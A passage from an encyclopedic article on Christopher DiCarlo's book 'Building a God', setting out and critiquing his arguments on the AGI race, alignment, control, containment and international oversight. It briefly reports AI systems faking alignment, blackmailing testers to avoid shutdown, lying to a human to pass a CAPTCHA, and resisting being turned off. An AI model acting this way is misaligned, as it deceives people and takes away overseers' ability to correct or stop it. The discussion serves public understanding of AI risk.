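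DiCarlo's biographies continued to list him as its Senior Researcher and Ethicist. They include a Global Data Innovation speaker profile written after his book came out in January 2025, and his author page at Humanist Perspectives, which includes his 2025 interview about the Laurier dispute. Neither is strong evidence that he still has the job, since hosts reuse biographies and an old title can stay in them for years.

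His last firmly dated lecture was an online talk for the Freethought Society and the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara on 20 September 2025, according to the Freethought Society's notice. There is no clear public record of what he did in 2026 or whether he was still at Convergence.

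## "Building a God": argument and reception

Prometheus Books released *Building a God: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It* on 21 January 2025, according to its NetGalley listing. The 352-page book cost $29.95. Texas A&M's library catalogue describes Prometheus as an imprint of the Globe Pequot Publishing Group, while Open Library lists the book under Rowman & Littlefield, which published DiCarlo's previous book.

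DiCarlo outlined the book to Jacobsen some months before it came out. The first part, "AI and What You Should Know", has chapters on the history of AI, its benefits and its harms. The second, "AI and What You Can Do About It", also has three chapters. Its first chapter covers critical thinking and ethical reasoning. DiCarlo teaches his ABCs and then the main ethical theories, so that readers who object to some use of AI can say why. For example, a utilitarian would ask whether it does the greatest good for the greatest number, while someone who starts from rights would refuse to sacrifice a few people to benefit the majority.

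The title reverses the religious story in which gods existed first and gave people rules to live by. DiCarlo says people are now building the god and have to decide what rules to give it. He uses the word mainly for a level of ability, that of a machine that sees connections people have missed. The comparison also shows why he considers the task urgent, because people, unlike a god giving commandments, would have authority over the machine only while it was weaker than they were.

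### Why DiCarlo wants rules first

DiCarlo's argument starts with the race to build AGI among OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which he says government defence agencies have also joined. Each fears that a rival will build it first, so none will slow down alone. He also suspects the technology billionaires of wanting to be pioneers, and each may believe that he has the technology safely under control.

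The pressure to race depends on how much the winner gets. In his Humanist Perspectives essay on AI and humanism, DiCarlo cites the writer Sam Harris for the claim that the first to reach AGI would be at least 500,000 years ahead. Bernstein's report of DiCarlo's talk to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara gives Harris's figure as 50 years. DiCarlo does not explain how either number was calculated. If a rival could catch up in a few months, losing would be bearable and everyone could be more cautious. But even an exaggerated prize can drive a race, because companies and governments act on what they believe they will win.

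He then argues that nobody knows whether such a machine would comply, turn violent or become conscious. Researchers also disagree about how to build one. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that some expect more computing power, data and energy to be enough, while others think AI needs a body before it can think like a person. A third group expects many separate systems to share what each learns. The investor Marc Andreessen sees nothing to worry about, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the machine to kill everyone. DiCarlo calls himself a realist rather than a doomsayer.

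He also warns that "you don't get a second chance" with a superintelligence that has escaped. Yet in the Santa Barbara talk he said the best hope was a survivable disaster, a "shot across the bow". Both can be true if a weaker system fails first and people take the failure as a warning. But if an AI improved itself as suddenly as DiCarlo fears, there might be no such warning.

DiCarlo concludes that even a 5% chance of disaster justifies strong precautions. Simple arithmetic supports him. If disaster means that everyone dies, a 5% chance among roughly 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. But precautions can also cause deaths. DiCarlo's own list of AI's benefits includes a system that finds pancreatic cancer at its first stage, and rules that held back such medicine for a decade would do serious harm. His argument therefore supports strict rules for the most powerful systems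 much better than it supports a general slowdown of AI.

The 5% is the low end of the unsourced 5% to 20% range that DiCarlo gave Jacobsen. He said the range was the result "when you take all the estimations, predictions, and forecasting". That sounds like a pooled estimate, but it fits poorly with his insistence that nobody knows. For an event that has never happened, a range of forecasts mostly reflects how worried the forecasters are. But DiCarlo's argument requires only a risk large enough to take seriously, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million will reject his conclusion whatever the experts' average is.

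His case for involving the public does not depend on how likely a disaster is. In the *Humanist Perspectives* essay he objects that venture capitalists and chief executives are making the most consequential decision in human history with little democratic oversight. He told Jacobsen that if a system escaped and shut down electrical grids, people would ask why nobody had informed them or given them a say, and that they have a right to know. He asks his audiences to follow AI news, talk to friends and politicians, and vote strategically. This would be a fair demand even if the technology turned out to be safe, since many of them could also lose their jobs to AI.

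### Alignment, control and containment

DiCarlo would try alignment first, then control, then containment. By control he means keeping the machine in a "box", and by containment he means dealing with a machine that has already got out.

That order has a weakness because, as DiCarlo himself warns in the *Humanist Perspectives* essay, a superintelligence could simulate alignment while pursuing other goals. Its builders would then think they had succeeded and might see no need to contain it. It would be safer to prepare control and containment for every powerful system, including those that appear aligned.

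Alignment can also fail without any initial deceit. DiCarlo borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell an AI to make paperclips as efficiently as possible. It does so until it runs out of raw material, then detects more in human bodies, which nobody told it not to use. DiCarlo thinks a list of prohibitions would not help much. He told the Santa Barbara audience that a superintelligence would instantly get around Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

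The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who disliked most of the book, accepted DiCarlo's criticism that programming "human values" into AI requires somebody to decide which values count and what acting on them means. But the reviewer found no better alternative in the book.

DiCarlo suggested the golden rule to Jacobsen, which he finds in some form in religions worldwide. He reasons that a machine would not want to harm itself and therefore should not harm others. This works only if the machine minds being harmed. A machine with thousands of copies of itself might not care what happened to any of them, and the rule would then not protect people. He also mentioned a proposal by Eric Drexler and others to have brilliant but not yet superintelligent AI help write the ethics. He asked himself whether that would be possible and answered, "We hope."

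His other proposal, the single-purpose "AGI angels", would work only if nobody united them. In the same interview, he says that the researchers who expect AGI to come from many systems sharing what they learn would get "all these angels together" to produce a single god. So besides keeping each system to one job, somebody would have to stop the systems from combining, which again requires rules that companies cannot ignore.

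### Technoselection

DiCarlo developed technoselection, his most distinctive idea, with Bullock and McKernon, two colleagues at Convergence. Their *Machine Evolution* presents it as the third stage in a history of selection. The first, natural selection, is blind and slow. In the second, artificial selection, people choose, as when breeders turned wolves into corgis or phone buyers preferred touchscreens to keypads. Technoselection begins when machines take over a growing share of the choosing.

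The three authors find machine counterparts for the main parts of biological evolution. A new phone inherits its screen and speakers from earlier models. A smart television recombines a television with a computer's internet connection. Clippy, the unpopular animated assistant in Microsoft's office programs, resembles a harmful mutation that died out. They also compare the development of machines to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed before Darwin that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Lamarck was wrong about animals such as giraffes, but a manufacturer can build what it learns from one model into the next.

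A reader of the post objected that evolution works by blind trial and occasional luck, whereas engineers improve AI deliberately. The reply conceded that the comparison was "pretty inexact" and said this was why the authors had a separate category for artificial selection.

The concession matters more than the reply suggests. In nature, animals that try to stay alive tend to leave more offspring, so a drive to survive spreads without anyone intending it. Deliberate design does not automatically produce that drive. If a machine designs its successor, the successor's traits depend on the first machine's goals, which brings back the alignment problem. Technoselection helps explain how quickly a bad goal could spread and grow more dangerous, but not where it would come from.

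Biologists have since discussed a related possibility. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can evolve. Such AI could be a major transition in the history of life, of which there have been only seven or eight in nearly 4 billion years. In that account, natural selection shapes the AI, which could restore the pressure to survive that deliberate design leaves out. This is more worrying than technoselection in one respect, since nobody would have to choose the trait.

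*Publishers Weekly* also criticized DiCarlo's account of the danger, complaining that he has AGI gaining consciousness and disobeying its ethical commands "by means unspecified". His other writing offers a partial answer, that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. The paperclip maker does harm without disobeying its instructions, and Bullock, DiCarlo and McKernon write that technoselection can happen whether or not machines are aware of anything.

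In the *Humanist Perspectives* essay, DiCarlo adds examples from AI systems that he says are not conscious. In controlled tests, systems resorted to blackmail when faced with possible shutdown, and GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. These are good examples of harmful behaviour without consciousness, though controlled tests do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. His example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within hours of going on Twitter, is weaker because people manipulated the chatbot rather than being manipulated by it.

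DiCarlo still invites the criticism. He told Jacobsen that a machine that became self-aware might not let people turn it off, but he did not explain how it would become self-aware. His argument would be clearer if he left out consciousness.

### An atomic agency for AI

DiCarlo wants an international body to oversee advanced AI, an idea that goes back to his 1990s accord. The notes for his interview on Keen On America, a podcast by the writer Andrew Keen, compare this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Joel, who hosts the podcast *Six Pixels of Separation*, reports that DiCarlo proposed either an IAEA for algorithms or "a kind of AI 'Geneva Conventions'", after the treaties that set limits on conduct in war. DiCarlo would need something stronger than either, because he wants a body that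 can shut a project down, and the IAEA can only report a violation for others to act on.

He also thinks AI is unlike nuclear weapons in a way that makes it more dangerous. A warhead is dormant until somebody uses it, and the threat of mutual destruction has kept its owners in line. A superintelligence could act without anyone giving an order. (The printed Jacobsen interview has DiCarlo adding that AI "does not exist as an entity on its own", which is the opposite of his point and probably a transcription error.)

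If DiCarlo is right about the difference between AI and nuclear weapons, the IAEA would be harder to imitate than he suggests. Inspectors can track uranium because it is physical and difficult to make, but anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it. Inspectors would have to monitor chips and data centres instead, and act before a dangerous system was running. Deterrence would also be weaker, because a country that expects to win the race and control the result does not expect to destroy itself.

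DiCarlo told the Santa Barbara audience that the United States has to work with China. He cited the Human Genome Project and nuclear weapons as cases where countries managed to cooperate. The genome project is a less useful precedent because its members gained by sharing their results, while each side in the AI race fears what the other would do with a lead. Nuclear agreements are a closer precedent, and they depended on each side being able to check the other's actions.

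DiCarlo told Jacobsen in 2024 that people expected AGI in two to ten years and that nobody was putting on the brakes. The forecast still looks reasonable in late 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems, although AGI would also have to match people in most other fields. The remark about brakes is out of date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *We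 need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's announcement, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would include independent checks, much as DiCarlo wants, but Britain still has to persuade other countries to join.

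### Reviews and interviews

*Publishers Weekly*, which had called DiCarlo's 2020 book useful and thorough, was much more critical of *Building a God*. Its reviewer called the book a "scattered treatise" and complained that AI almost disappears during a chapter-length explanation of basic ethics and critical thinking, with sections on cultural relativism and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The reviewer also said that long block quotations on nearly every page made the book feel like a collection of other people's thoughts, and concluded that it did not stand out in a crowded field.

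DiCarlo included the chapter on ethics deliberately. He told Jacobsen that he wanted readers to be able to work out for themselves whether developments in AI are good or bad. That is a sensible aim for someone who has taught critical thinking for decades, but it does not excuse neglecting AI for a whole chapter, since he could have taught the same theories through decisions about AI.

The reviewer also found it hyperbolic to claim that controlling AI matters more than climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. DiCarlo has stood by the claim, telling the Santa Barbara audience that AI was a more important issue than nuclear weapons or the climate, and that getting it right could solve both climate change and hunger. He expects superintelligence to arrive soon and to be able to do this, which makes his ranking easier to understand, but someone who doubts either part has no reason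 to put AI first.

The book may appeal more to readers new to the subject. One of the two early readers in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, Brandi S, had a beginner's knowledge of AI and found the book informative and more in depth about what AI is and the ethical problems it could bring. The other, Harish P, mostly described the book and called DiCarlo a "renowned ethicist", the phrase that also opens the publisher's description. The book also received some academic notice when Tolbert (2025) covered it in *Book Review* for *The Journal of Values-Based Leadership*.

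Podcast hosts gave the book more attention, which was the purpose of Convergence's publicity funding. Joel called it "sobering yet practical" and DiCarlo "a clear-eyed voice", though he wrote this to promote his own episode. Keen was less enthusiastic and grouped DiCarlo with "so many other self-styled ethicists" who call for guardrails, but he summarised the argument fairly and did not say it was wrong.

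Bernstein's report of the Santa Barbara talk was sympathetic. One reader commented sceptically, accepting that AI had serious dangers but putting threats to human survival "more in the fear/anger-mongering category". Someone, evidently Bernstein, replied that he had spent time in MIT's AI laboratories as a teenager, when leading researchers also thought that AGI was coming soon. Their whole approach proved to be a dead end. He still expected AI to bring radical change very soon, and wrote that for about 25 years his only real hope had been that it would rescue people from the mess they had made of the world.
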